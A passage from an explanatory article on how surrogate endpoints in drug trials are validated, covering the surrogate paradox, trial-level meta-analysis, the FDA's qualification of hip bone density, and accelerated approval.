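If the marker captures the drug's whole effect on the clinical outcome, no effect remains after adjusting for the marker, and the proportion explained (PE) is 1. If the marker captures none of the effect, the adjustment changes nothing and PE is 0.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8 per cent of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, against 6.9 per cent of those on the drug. The drug's effect on the log odds, β, was −0.261 before adjustment for each man's cholesterol one year into the trial and −0.131 after it. Cholesterol therefore explained about half of the benefit, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 per cent to 591 per cent.

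The interval is so wide because β, the treatment effect, is the denominator, and the trial's estimate of β was only about two standard errors from zero, barely enough to show that there was an effect. (A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance.) Freedman and colleagues calculated that the estimate needs to be roughly four standard errors from zero, which takes about four times as many patients. Even then the method is weak. If a marker truly explained the whole effect, a similar trial with an effect of four standard errors would have a 92 per cent chance of showing that the marker explained at least half of it, but only a 25 per cent chance of showing that it explained at least three quarters.

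A bigger problem is that the proportion explained is not a true proportion, because it can fall below 0 or exceed 100 per cent. In the ovarian cancer data it was 134 per cent, because the estimated effect of the treatment changed direction after the adjustment. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) defines the quantity as the effect that passes through the surrogate divided by the total effect. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by improving the marker but causes 8 through a side effect. The drug prevents 2 deaths overall, so the proportion explained is 500 per cent. If the side effect causes 12 deaths instead, the drug is harmful overall and the proportion explained is minus 500 per cent. The measure is therefore hardest to interpret when a drug does harm that bypasses the marker.

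### A marker that matters, a drug that improves it, and worse survival

Even if researchers overcame these problems and established that the drug improves the marker on average, and that a better marker improves survival on average, it wouldn't follow that the drug saves lives. In 2007 the statisticians Chen, Geng and Jia showed that this is true even when the drug has no side effects and affects patients only through the marker.

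Consider 100 patients of three kinds.

| Patients | What the drug does to the marker | They survive only if the marker is | Result of giving the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Corrects it | Uncorrected | All 40 die who would have lived |
| 30 | Worsens it | Good | All 30 die who would have lived |
| 30 | Nothing | Good | No change |

Of 100 patients, the drug corrects the marker in 40 and worsens it in 30, an average improvement of 10 percentage points. If doctors could give every patient a good marker, 60 would survive, compared with 40 if they gave every patient a bad one. A good marker thus improves survival by 20 points on average, yet the drug kills 70 patients.

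The treatment does this because it improves the marker in the patients who needed it left alone, and the averages don't distinguish those patients from the others. The example is less far-fetched than it sounds, because an abnormal reading can be the body's way of compensating for something else, but the numbers are deliberately extreme.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a less extreme example from Chen, Geng and Jia, loosely modelled on the antiarrhythmic drugs. The drug greatly improves the marker in 70 per cent of patients, but nearly all of those patients survive whatever happens to their marker. In the other 30 per cent, survival depends almost entirely on the marker, and the drug makes the marker somewhat worse. On average, the drug improves the marker by 62 points and a good marker improves survival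 by 30 points, yet the drug lowers survival by 5 points.

In both examples, an unmeasured patient characteristic affects both the marker and survival. If there were no such characteristic and no side effects, researchers could predict the treatment's effect on survival by multiplying the two average effects. Doing so for the 100 patients gives a predicted gain of 2 points (0.10 × 0.20), but the true result is a loss of 70. Randomisation doesn't help, because it balances the treatment groups but leaves the link between marker and survival confounded within each group.

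Chen, Geng and Jia worked out conditions that rule out the paradox, but these involve the unmeasured characteristic, so researchers can't check them. Yin and colleagues found a condition that researchers can check with marker data from the new trial and outcomes from earlier control patients. The marker's average effect on survival must exceed a threshold. In both examples, the threshold is the share of treated patients with a bad marker plus the share of untreated patients who had a good marker and survived. For the 100 patients it is 90 points, far above the marker's actual effect of 20. In the antiarrhythmic example it is about 37 points, against an actual effect of 30. A marker must have a large effect on survival to pass this test, and researchers often lack a trustworthy estimate of that effect.

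*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) recounts a proof by Ju and Geng that a surrogate can avoid the paradox for average outcomes and still mislead about how outcomes are distributed across patients.

### One data point per trial

Another approach is to compare results across past trials instead of asking how the marker works. If many trials have measured both the marker and the outcome, researchers can see whether the treatments that improved the marker most also improved the outcome most. Buyse and colleagues developed this into a two-stage procedure.

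In the first stage they estimate two treatment effects in every trial. For the patients in trial i,

S = mᵢ + αᵢZ + error

T = nᵢ + βᵢZ + error

Here mᵢ and nᵢ are the average results in the control group, αᵢ is the effect of the treatment on the surrogate, and βᵢ is its effect on the true outcome. In the second stage they plot one point per trial, with αᵢ along the bottom and βᵢ up the side, and fit a line:

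βᵢ = c + kαᵢ + error

The trial-level R², the usual measure of trial-level surrogacy, is the share of the variation in βᵢ that αᵢ accounts for. When αᵢ is the only predictor, it equals cov(α, β)² / (var α × var β), the squared correlation between the two effects. It ranges from 0, where a treatment's effect on the marker doesn't help predict its effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts that effect exactly.

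They also calculate an individual-level R², which is the squared correlation between S and T among patients, after removing differences due to the trial and the treatment. It measures whether a patient with a better reading than others on the same treatment also tends to do better. This helps a doctor give a prognosis, but a regulator needs the trial-level R² to predict what a treatment will do. The two figures can differ greatly, as the breast cancer data below show.

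This method also avoids some of the problems with Prentice's condition. It doesn't require a statistically significant effect on either endpoint, and it produces a prediction for a new trial with a margin of error.

Buyse and colleagues tested their method on four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients, which compared chemotherapy with and without adriamycin. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four trials were too few to fit a line, so they split the two larger ones by hospital to get 50 units. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival in advanced ovarian cancer, though using it would save little time because most patients died within a year of progression.

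The predictions were less impressive than the R². In one of the smaller trials, with 274 patients, adriamycin lengthened the time to progression by about 28 per cent. The model predicted that patients would live about 19 per cent longer, which was close to the actual figure of about 15 per cent, but the margin of error ran from roughly 8 per cent shorter survival to 53 per cent longer.

There is also reason to doubt the 0.94. Nearly all of the 50 units were single hospitals, some with only a handful of patients. If the healthier patients in a small hospital happened to receive the same regimen, that regimen would look better there on both endpoints, whatever the drugs did. Part of the trial-level correlation therefore probably reflects the patient-level correlation. Since every hospital compared the same two regimens, the result is also little evidence about other drugs.

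Their other example was a trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. They asked whether the change in eyesight at 6 months could replace the change at 12 months. Although both were the same measurement on the same patients, the trial-level R² was only 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. They judged both values too low for the 6-month change to serve as a substitute. Prentice's approach would have been inconclusive, because the drug's effect was not statistically significant at either time.

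There is no agreed value of R² at which a surrogate is accepted. Weir and Taylor report that some agencies, including the German institute that evaluates medicines, have set cut-offs, but expect the right value to depend on the context.

### How big an effect on the marker is enough?

In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) explains that this is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict a non-zero effect on the true outcome. It is more practical than an R² because a company can use it to work out what result its next trial needs.

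Suppose many cancer trials have measured both progression-free survival and overall survival. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is 0 when the drug does nothing and negative when it helps. Say the fitted line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, and that predictions from it have a standard error of 0.1. For a new drug whose log hazard ratio on the surrogate is x, the 95 per cent prediction interval for the log hazard ratio for death is

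0.5x ± 1.96 × 0.1

For a predicted benefit, the whole interval must lie below 0, so 0.5x + 0.196 < 0, or x < −0.392. Since x is the logarithm of the hazard ratio on the surrogate, that hazard ratio must be below e^(−0.392), or about 0.68.

| Hazard ratio for progression or death | Predicted hazard ratio for death | 95 per cent prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 to 1.05 |
| 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
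| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.94 |

A drug that cuts the rate of progression by a quarter would normally count as a success, but researchers couldn't use this line to predict that it prolongs life at all. The threshold depends heavily on the prediction error. If the standard error were 0.05, a hazard ratio of 0.82 would be enough, but if it were 0.2, the drug would need a hazard ratio of 0.46, which few drugs achieve.

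The calculation also treats the new drug's effect on the surrogate as known exactly. A real trial estimates that effect with some uncertainty, so the observed hazard ratio has to be lower still.

### Colon cancer and breast cancer

Surgeons can often remove a colon cancer completely, and patients then take chemotherapy to stop it from coming back. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival As a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies* (Sargent et al., 2005) pooled individual records from 18 randomised trials with 20,898 patients to find out whether disease-free survival after three years could replace overall survival after five.

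The hazard ratios for the two endpoints had a correlation of 0.92 across the trials, or an R² of about 0.85. Significance tests on the two endpoints led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 treatment comparisons. The timing of recurrences and deaths helps to explain this agreement. About 80 per cent of recurrences happened in the first three years, and patients whose cancer came back usually died of it, after a median of 12 months. Treatments therefore affected survival mainly by preventing recurrences. The trials tested treatments built around one drug, fluorouracil, so they provide much weaker evidence about drugs that work differently.

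Many patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. If a pathologist then finds no invasive cancer left in the breast or the lymph nodes, the patient has had a pathological complete response. This response can be measured in months instead of years. *Pathological complete response and clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar et al., 2014) reported the CTNeoBC analysis, which pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients.

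The marker, complete response, strongly predicted how individual patients fared. Compared with patients without a complete response, those with one had a hazard ratio of 0.36 (95 per cent interval 0.31 to 0.42) for death and 0.48 for event-free survival, which counts progression and recurrence as well as death. But across trials, a treatment's effect on the complete response rate was only weakly associated with its effect on survival. The R² was 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) for event-free survival and 0.24 (0.00 to 0.70) for overall survival.

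One explanation is that complete response partly identifies patients who would have done well anyway, because their tumours were easier to treat. Another is that the trials could not have detected the relationship even if it were real. Suppose a drug raises the complete response rate from 20 to 30 per cent, and a complete response cuts a patient's five-year risk of death from 25 to 10 per cent. The five-year death rate would fall only from 22 to 20.5 per cent. A trial with 1,000 patients can't distinguish that from chance, so the points on the plot would scatter widely even with a perfect marker.

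The wide interval for overall survival leaves both explanations open. The analysis failed to validate complete response as a surrogate for comparing treatments, but it did not show that complete response is a bad one. There may also be a technical difficulty, since complete response is a yes-or-no marker and survival is a length of time. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that nobody had comprehensively simulated how well the usual R² estimates perform for that combination.

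### What the method needs

The trial-level method needs many randomised trials that measured both endpoints, so researchers can validate a surrogate only after spending years collecting data on the outcome it is meant to replace. Buyse and colleagues used simulations to test how many trials are needed just to fit their full model. With 50 trials, the software found a solution in at least 98 per cent of simulated data sets. With 10 trials that differed little from one another, it found one in only 44 per cent. The trials also have to differ in how well their treatments worked, because a line fitted to a tight cluster of points could have almost any slope. This may partly explain the problem with the breast cancer data.

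The new treatment also has to resemble the old ones. The fitted line is based on drugs already tested, and a new drug may have a side effect that none of them had. Buyse and colleagues describe the assumption that a new treatment will follow the same line as a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) partly relaxes this assumption with a model in which each class of treatment has its own relationship between marker and outcome, and estimates for classes with few trials also draw on data from the others. This helps with a new drug in a known class, but for the first drug of a new class there are no trials of that class to include in the model.

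Many decisions about drugs go ahead without any of this evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) examined selected cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for. The appraisal documents contain a measure of association for only 6 of the 37 surrogate endpoints. In at least one case, clinical opinion was the only support for the surrogate.

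### Subgroups and learned surrogates

Recent work has concentrated on two weaknesses of the trial-level method: it yields one verdict for everybody, and it takes the marker as given.

Li and Wei (2026), in *SurroPilot*, argue that a marker which predicts benefit for one group of patients may fail in another. The CTNeoBC data suggest this too, since complete response predicted survival most strongly in patients with aggressive tumour types. Li and Wei look for subgroups in which a large part of a drug's effect passes through the marker, using mediation analysis to separate that part from the rest. SurroPilot is software in which a language model helps researchers prepare the data and choose variables, while established statistical code does the estimation. Li and Wei demonstrated it on an HIV trial.

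Mediation analysis can work with a single trial, which is useful when few trials exist. But it requires the assumption that researchers have measured everything that affects both the marker and the outcome. The surrogate paradox arises when that assumption is false, and dividing patients into smaller groups doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, combine several measurements taken after treatment into a single surrogate score, which a new trial then uses as its outcome. They learn the formula for the score from past data, and explain that choosing the formula that best predicts the outcome in past patients fails when something else causes both the measurements and the outcome. This is the same mistake as in CAST, but with a learned score instead of a single marker.

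Choosing a score that combines several measurements by matching its average treatment effect to the average effect on the outcome doesn't work well, because almost any single marker that the drug moves can pass that check if researchers multiply it by the right constant. Margueritte and colleagues therefore look for a score that matches the drug's effect on the outcome separately for different kinds of patient, which is much harder to do by accident. In simulations and in data from one real experiment, their best method predicted the true effect better than established methods did. The method assumes a version of Prentice's condition, that the drug affects the outcome only through the measurements in the score. They consider this more plausible for a large set of measurements than for a single one, but it still has to be argued case by case.

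Using an AI model's output as a surrogate requires the same assumption. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider a model trained to predict heart failure from heart tracings. Doctors would record a tracing before and after a treatment and take the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect. The model learns from untreated patients, so its predictions hold for treated ones only if the treatment acts in a way that shows up in the tracing. Dean and colleagues note that this requirement is much stronger than accurate prediction, and that nobody can test it without outcomes from treated patients.

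They think the requirement is easy to meet when the AI only automates a measurement that experts already accept, such as grading a liver biopsy. In other cases, they suggest following a few treated patients until the real outcome is known, then using the difference between prediction and outcome to correct the estimate for everyone else.

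## Which markers have earned trust, and how long did it take?

Few markers have the record of randomised trials that the trial-level method needs, but bone mineral density now does. On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted it as a validated surrogate for broken bones, twelve years after a group of academics started pooling the trials. It was the first surrogate endpoint qualified through the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program, which Congress set up in 2016 under the 21st Century Cures Act. Companies usually negotiate the use of a surrogate with the FDA one drug at a time, but any company may use a qualified marker for its stated purpose.

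### A marker with a bad reputation

Since the 1980s, doctors have measured bone density with a low-dose X-ray scan called DXA, which they use to diagnose osteoporosis. In one large study of American women, those in the lowest quarter for hip density broke their hips about ten times as often as those in the highest quarter. This figure comes from the *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), which the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), the charity that managed the project, submitted to the FDA.

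That is a strong correlation, but in the sodium fluoride trial of 1990, bones had become denser and still broke. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large trials that counted fractures. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that fluoride was a poor guide to other drugs. Fluoride enters the mineral crystals in bone and leaves the bone denser but more brittle, whereas nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone. The institute also thinks that today's animal tests, which check whether denser bones are stronger, would have stopped fluoride before it reached patients.

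Fractures are infrequent, so trials that measure them typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants, run for three to five years and cost more than $500 million. Merck enrolled more than 16,000 women to test odanacatib, in a programme that cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. The drug reduced fractures, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed that it raised the risk of stroke.

### Finding the data

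Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School co-founded the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) in 2013 and led it with Dennis Black and Richard Eastell. They needed the records of old trials rather than a new trial, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured bone density.

They eventually collected 52 randomised trials with about 160,000 participants. Black said they approached about 15 companies, according to *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), a release from the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR). Merck supplied ten trials of the drug alendronate as well as the odanacatib data. Two government-funded trials of hormone therapy added 27,500 women.

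Some drugs had changed owners through mergers and licensing deals, so the team first had to work out who held the records. The companies were generally willing to help, but each transfer needed its own legal agreement, and companies with trials still running could not share interim results. The team converted the files, which arrived in different formats, to one template. Under the agreements, the University of California, San Francisco holds the data and can use them for research on surrogates but cannot pass them on, so anyone who wants to repeat the analysis would have to negotiate with the companies again.

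### What the pooled trials showed

Black, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker*, analysed the 23 placebo-controlled trials with suitable data, which had 91,779 participants. They fitted a line relating each drug's 24-month gain in hip density over placebo to its reduction in fractures. The trial-level R² was 0.73 for spine fractures, 0.53 for fractures outside the spine and 0.41 for hip fractures alone.

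Hip fractures matter most to patients, since about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. They are also rare, which partly explains the low figure. Only 1,600 of the roughly 17,800 fractures in the 2018 pooled data were hip fractures, so each trial's estimate of the effect on hips was imprecise.

The surrogate threshold effect ranged from a gain of 1.42 per cent over placebo for spine fractures to 3.18 per cent for hip fractures. In its earlier filing to the FDA, the project had suggested a stricter standard, under which the probability of a real reduction in fractures should perhaps be as high as 99.9 per cent. It estimated that this would take a gain of 4 to 5 per cent.

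A remaining worry was that the relationship between bone density and fractures might hold only for familiar drugs. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, compared drugs that slow the breakdown of bone with all drugs together. At 24 months, the R² for spine fractures was 0.78 for the first group and 0.73 for all drugs. This is mildly reassuring, but only two of the 14 trials in the all-drug analysis tested a drug of another kind. There were too few trials of drugs that build new bone, which the project expects companies to develop next, to fit a separate line for them.

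Odanacatib's effect on fractures fell on or close to the fitted line, so bone density would have predicted it well, but density could not have predicted the strokes. A trial that uses density instead of fractures may need only 500 to 1,000 patients, which is probably too few to detect a modest rise in strokes. The filing listed this as one of the two main risks of accepting the marker and proposed larger and longer safety studies, perhaps after approval.

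### Three stages at the FDA

The Biomarker Qualification Program has three stages.

| Stage | What the team had to supply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | The marker, its intended use and the need for it | First letter in 2016, update in 2018 |
| Qualification plan | The evidence so far, the gaps in it, and the analyses that would fill them | Accepted by 2022 |
| Full qualification package | The finished analyses, with data documented to the FDA's specifications | Submitted August 2023, decided December 2025 |

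In its reply to the first letter, the FDA said it preferred the percentage change in bone density, because that does not depend on the make of the scanner. It added that there might be a threshold above which it would be comfortable accepting that a drug prevents fractures. Its published standards called for a regression across trials and an estimate of how much of a drug's effect on fractures the change in density explains. Black and colleagues put that share at between 44 and 67 per cent.

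The team was still preparing its qualification plan in March 2021, according to Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021). After the team submitted its final package, the FDA promised a decision by January 2025 but missed that date by eleven months. The last stage took 28 months, whereas the FDA usually decides on a new drug within about six months of the final submission.

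The FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip density over 24 months, measured by DXA scan, for use in phase 3 trials (the large, late trials that support approval) in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. As a validated surrogate, it can support regular approval. The project's own filing had been more cautious, envisaging accelerated approval and calling for each new drug to reduce spine fractures in a human trial and to produce bone of normal quality in animals. The FDA's announcement contains neither condition and gives no minimum gain in density.

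Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, describes two limits on the decision. The evidence concerns average differences between groups, so a doctor cannot use one patient's scan to predict whether that patient will break a bone. A drug that prevents fractures through a new mechanism, without much effect on hip density, may need a different kind of evidence.

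### Who pays for a marker that nobody owns?

SABRE spent roughly $2 million over more than a decade, most of it from companies, including Amgen, Eli Lilly, Merck and Roche Diagnostics. The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research also contributed, and the National Dairy Council gave a grant. The FDA gave $225,766 towards the final package, according to *Regulatory qualification for DXA bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint* (2022), an entry in NIH RePORTER, the government's database of research grants. A second grant of $250,000 in 2024 covered answering reviewers' questions and planning how companies would use the marker.

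Companies and the National Institutes of Health donated the data, so the money went on collecting and cleaning the records, analysing them and dealing with the regulator. The leaders did the work alongside teaching, research and patient care. Bouxsein called it "a passion project", and Black said that more staff to handle the data would have made it faster.

The $2 million budget is less than half a per cent of the cost of one fracture trial. The Institute for Progress estimates that a trial using bone density could cost under $100 million, so one company could recover the budget many times over on its first drug. (The institute assumed trials of less than 18 months, which is optimistic now that the FDA has specified a change over 24 months.) But a qualified marker is open to competitors who paid nothing, and no company can patent it. Qualification can also outlast a company's interest in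 the disease.

The institute's list of sponsors does not include Entera Bio, which is developing an osteoporosis pill. In July 2025, five months before the decision, the FDA agreed that the company could use bone density as the endpoint of its phase 3 trial. This was good news for patients, but other companies could conclude that negotiating with the FDA was cheaper than paying for qualification.

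The institute counted only five surrogates moving through the programme. Two were versions of the same marker, liver stiffness, and in both cases the sponsor owned the device that measures it. Apparently companies will pay to validate a marker if they can sell the instrument. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* recommends predictable review times and assurance that reviewers of individual drugs will rely on qualifications the FDA has granted.

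### HIV, blood pressure and cholesterol

Regulators came to trust viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, within a few years in the 1990s. Researchers had earlier relied on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In the Concorde trial, patients who started the drug zidovudine at once kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but they did not survive longer. Viral load is closer to the cause of the illness. In 1997 the FDA's advisers reviewed pooled trials with more than 5,000 patients, in which larger falls in viral load were associated with a lower risk of AIDS or death across a range of drug combinations. The FDA then accepted lasting suppression of the virus as evidence for regular approval. The evidence came quickly because so many patients were dying. In one 1997 trial, adding a protease inhibitor, then a new type of drug, halved the rate of AIDS or death over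 a median follow-up of only 38 weeks.

Blood pressure took decades and many trials to earn trust. In 1967 doctors at US veterans' hospitals reported a trial of 143 men with very high pressure, in which there were 27 severe complications on placebo and 2 on treatment. In 2009 Malcolm Law and colleagues pooled 147 trials and found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 points cut strokes by about 41 per cent and coronary events by about 22 per cent, with broadly similar results for the main classes of drug. But the trial-level R² for diastolic pressure (the lower number) and stroke is 0.58, below the 0.65 that researchers often call strong. Blood pressure is also a less reliable marker for other outcomes. In the ALLHAT trial, patients on doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on a diuretic, although their systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 points higher.

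LDL cholesterol first earned trust as a marker for statins. A pooled analysis of 26 statin trials with about 170,000 people found that lowering LDL by 1 millimole per litre prevented roughly a fifth of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. It took longer to learn whether the same relationship held for other drugs. The FDA approved ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol from food, in 2002 based on its LDL effect. A trial reported in 2015 found a small benefit to patients, close to what the statin trials predicted. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL but increased deaths, so this trust should not extend automatically to every new drug.

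### Blood sugar and the heart

The usual marker in diabetes is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Large trials in the 1990s showed that lowering it protects the small blood vessels of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The evidence was much weaker for heart attacks, even though heart disease is the most common cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes. In the main British trial of these patients, those with better control of their blood sugar had 16 per cent fewer heart attacks, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

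The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered HbA1c. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials. They counted 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the smaller comparison groups, an odds ratio of 1.43 (95 per cent interval 1.03 to 1.98). They also counted 39 cardiovascular deaths on rosiglitazone and 22 in the comparison groups, but the interval for that odds ratio, 0.98 to 2.74, included no difference.

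Critics objected that most of the trials were short and not designed to record heart attacks, and that Nissen and Wolski had only summaries of the data. With so few events, a handful of cases in either direction could change the conclusion. The manufacturer's own long trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients. It found no overall difference in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions (hazard ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16), but patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, which could have influenced the reporting of events. Heart failure roughly doubled on rosiglitazone. The FDA severely restricted the drug in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after independent researchers re-examined the trial's records.

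Nobody established that rosiglitazone causes heart attacks, but eight years after its approval, with the drug in very wide use, it was unclear from the trials whether it made the most common cause of death in diabetes more or less likely. The ACCORD trial further weakened the case for HbA1c as a marker. Doctors used a mixture of drugs to push HbA1c well below the usual target, and 257 patients died, compared with 203 under standard treatment.

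In December 2008 the FDA began asking makers of new type 2 diabetes drugs for evidence of heart safety. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk of major cardiovascular events was below 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to keep collecting evidence after approval until the limit fell below 1.3. For a drug with no effect on the heart, by the usual formula with 90 per cent power, a company needs about 122 events to rule out 1.8 and about 611 to rule out 1.3. If 2 per cent of patients have an event each year, reaching 611 events means following about 10,000 people for three years.

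The trials that followed showed that HbA1c is a poor predictor of a drug's effects on the heart. Saxagliptin and empagliflozin both lower blood sugar, but saxagliptin raised hospital admissions for heart failure by 27 per cent, while empagliflozin cut cardiovascular deaths by 38 per cent. Regulators still accept HbA1c as a basis for regular approval because it is a surrogate for damage to small blood vessels.

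### Residual disease in myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a bone marrow cancer that patients now often survive for many years, so trials that wait for deaths are slow. Modern laboratory tests can detect minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells that remain in the marrow after treatment. Researchers count a patient as negative if a test that can detect one tumour cell in 100,000 normal cells finds none.

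The FDA co-sponsored its first workshops on residual disease as a marker in 2012. In April 2024 its advisory committee reviewed analyses of thousands of randomised patients from several trials and voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported using the marker for accelerated approval. Patients who became negative for residual disease did much better than those who did not, but across trials there was a weaker relationship between a treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on patients' outcomes. Complete response in breast cancer had the same kind of gap.

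The FDA has since issued draft guidance on how to use the marker. According to The Cancer Letter's *FDA's guidance on MRD in MM goes beyond the ODAC vote* (2026), the guidance rests on the distinction between a validated surrogate and an endpoint that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit. Residual disease is in the second group, so it supports only accelerated approval. Myeloma researchers have spent about as long as the bone researchers did and have reached a lower level of regulatory acceptance.

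### How good are the markers already on the list?

The FDA's table of surrogates that have supported approvals has more than 100 entries for adults, but only bone density has been through all three stages of the qualification programme. *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic chronic disease treatments* (2024), by Joshua Wallach and colleagues, covers 37 of the listed markers, used for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. The team searched the medical literature up to March 2023 for meta-analyses linking treatment effects on each marker to effects on a clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the markers (59 per cent) and at least one for each of the other 15, but few of those meta-analyses reported strong associations.

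A marker can be good even if no meta-analysis supports it. A rare inherited disease may never have enough trials to pool, and some entries in the table are for outcomes that researchers cannot ethically study. For example, the table lists an antibody response for anthrax vaccines under a rule that lets the FDA rely on animal studies, because researchers cannot expose volunteers to anthrax. But the evidence is often missing for common diseases too, where neither reason applies.

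Cancer surrogates have been studied more, and most of the results are poor. Walia, Haslam and Prasad, in *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, collected every analysis of a surrogate that the FDA published between 2005 and 2022. The 15 analyses compared surrogates with survival or with other surrogates, and one found a strong correlation with overall survival. Some of the weak results may be due to limited data, as may have happened with breast cancer, but those surrogates would still fall short of the standard for regular approval.

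In 2016 Kim and Prasad examined 25 accelerated and 30 regular approvals of cancer drugs based on surrogates. They found no formal analysis linking the surrogate to survival for 14 of the accelerated approvals and 11 of the regular ones, according to ecancer's *Surrogate endpoints poor proxy for survival in cancer drug approval process*. For regular approval, where the surrogate is supposed to be established, 15 drugs had the most rigorous type of analysis, and only three of those analyses found a strong correlation with survival.

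Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020), in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, reviewed 194 approvals between 1992 and 2019. In 64 of them, the FDA accepted a surrogate it had never used before for that cancer, and only four of these 64 surrogates correlated relatively strongly with outcomes that matter to patients, as the Lown Institute's *Cancer drug approvals with new surrogate endpoints are common and concerning* reports.

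Wallach told Emory University that the FDA should add a summary of the supporting evidence to its table of surrogate endpoints, which now lists the disease, the marker, the type of approval and how the drug works.

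## What must still be shown after approval on a surrogate?

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug based on a marker with far less evidence behind it than bone density has, as long as the company goes on to test whether patients benefit. Karas notes in *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval* that commentators have likened this to a social compromise, in which patients get promising drugs sooner and the company promises to run confirmatory trials.

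Patients bear much of the risk of accelerated approval. Some will take a drug that turns out not to work. The trials are also usually smaller or shorter than those for regular approval, so rare or delayed side effects may not have appeared yet.

### A response to AIDS

Since 1962 US law has required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug works. In the 1980s people with AIDS were dying while they waited for such trials to finish. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces accelerated approval to that delay. The FDA proposed its accelerated approval rule in April 1992 and issued it that December. Congress wrote the programme into law in 1997, and in 2012 it told the FDA to consider how severe and how rare a disease is and whether other treatments exist.

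Companies later used the pathway mostly for cancer drugs, and more recently also for rare diseases. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, including that of imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck says that its cancer drug pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner than it would have by the regular route. By one estimate, early access to cancer drugs had added a total of 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That is an average of about three and a half months each, though some patients will have gained years and others nothing.

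Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that the pathway now solves an economic problem as well as one of timing. Small biotechnology companies use it to start earning revenue before paying for long trials.

### What "reasonably likely" means

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires that a drug treat a serious or life-threatening disease. The drug must also affect either a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" or an intermediate clinical endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a later benefit. The FDA's own rules add that the drug must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. In *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for companies, the FDA interprets these requirements together to mean that the drug must address an unmet medical need. A drug that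 is about as effective as existing ones could still qualify if it works in a different way and many patients respond differently to it.

The lower standard applies only to the link between the marker and the benefit. A company still needs substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that its drug changes the marker. If a drug shrinks tumours in a badly run trial, the FDA can reject it even if tumour shrinkage is a good surrogate.

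Judging the link between a surrogate and clinical benefit is harder. The FDA considers the biology of the disease, patterns in populations, and trials of other drugs, especially related ones. Trial-level evidence is the strongest support, but companies often don't have it, particularly in rare diseases. The FDA says evidence of a drug's activity in the body is not enough on its own. For example, a drug that lowers a fever may not treat the infection. The agency also cites extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol as cautionary examples.

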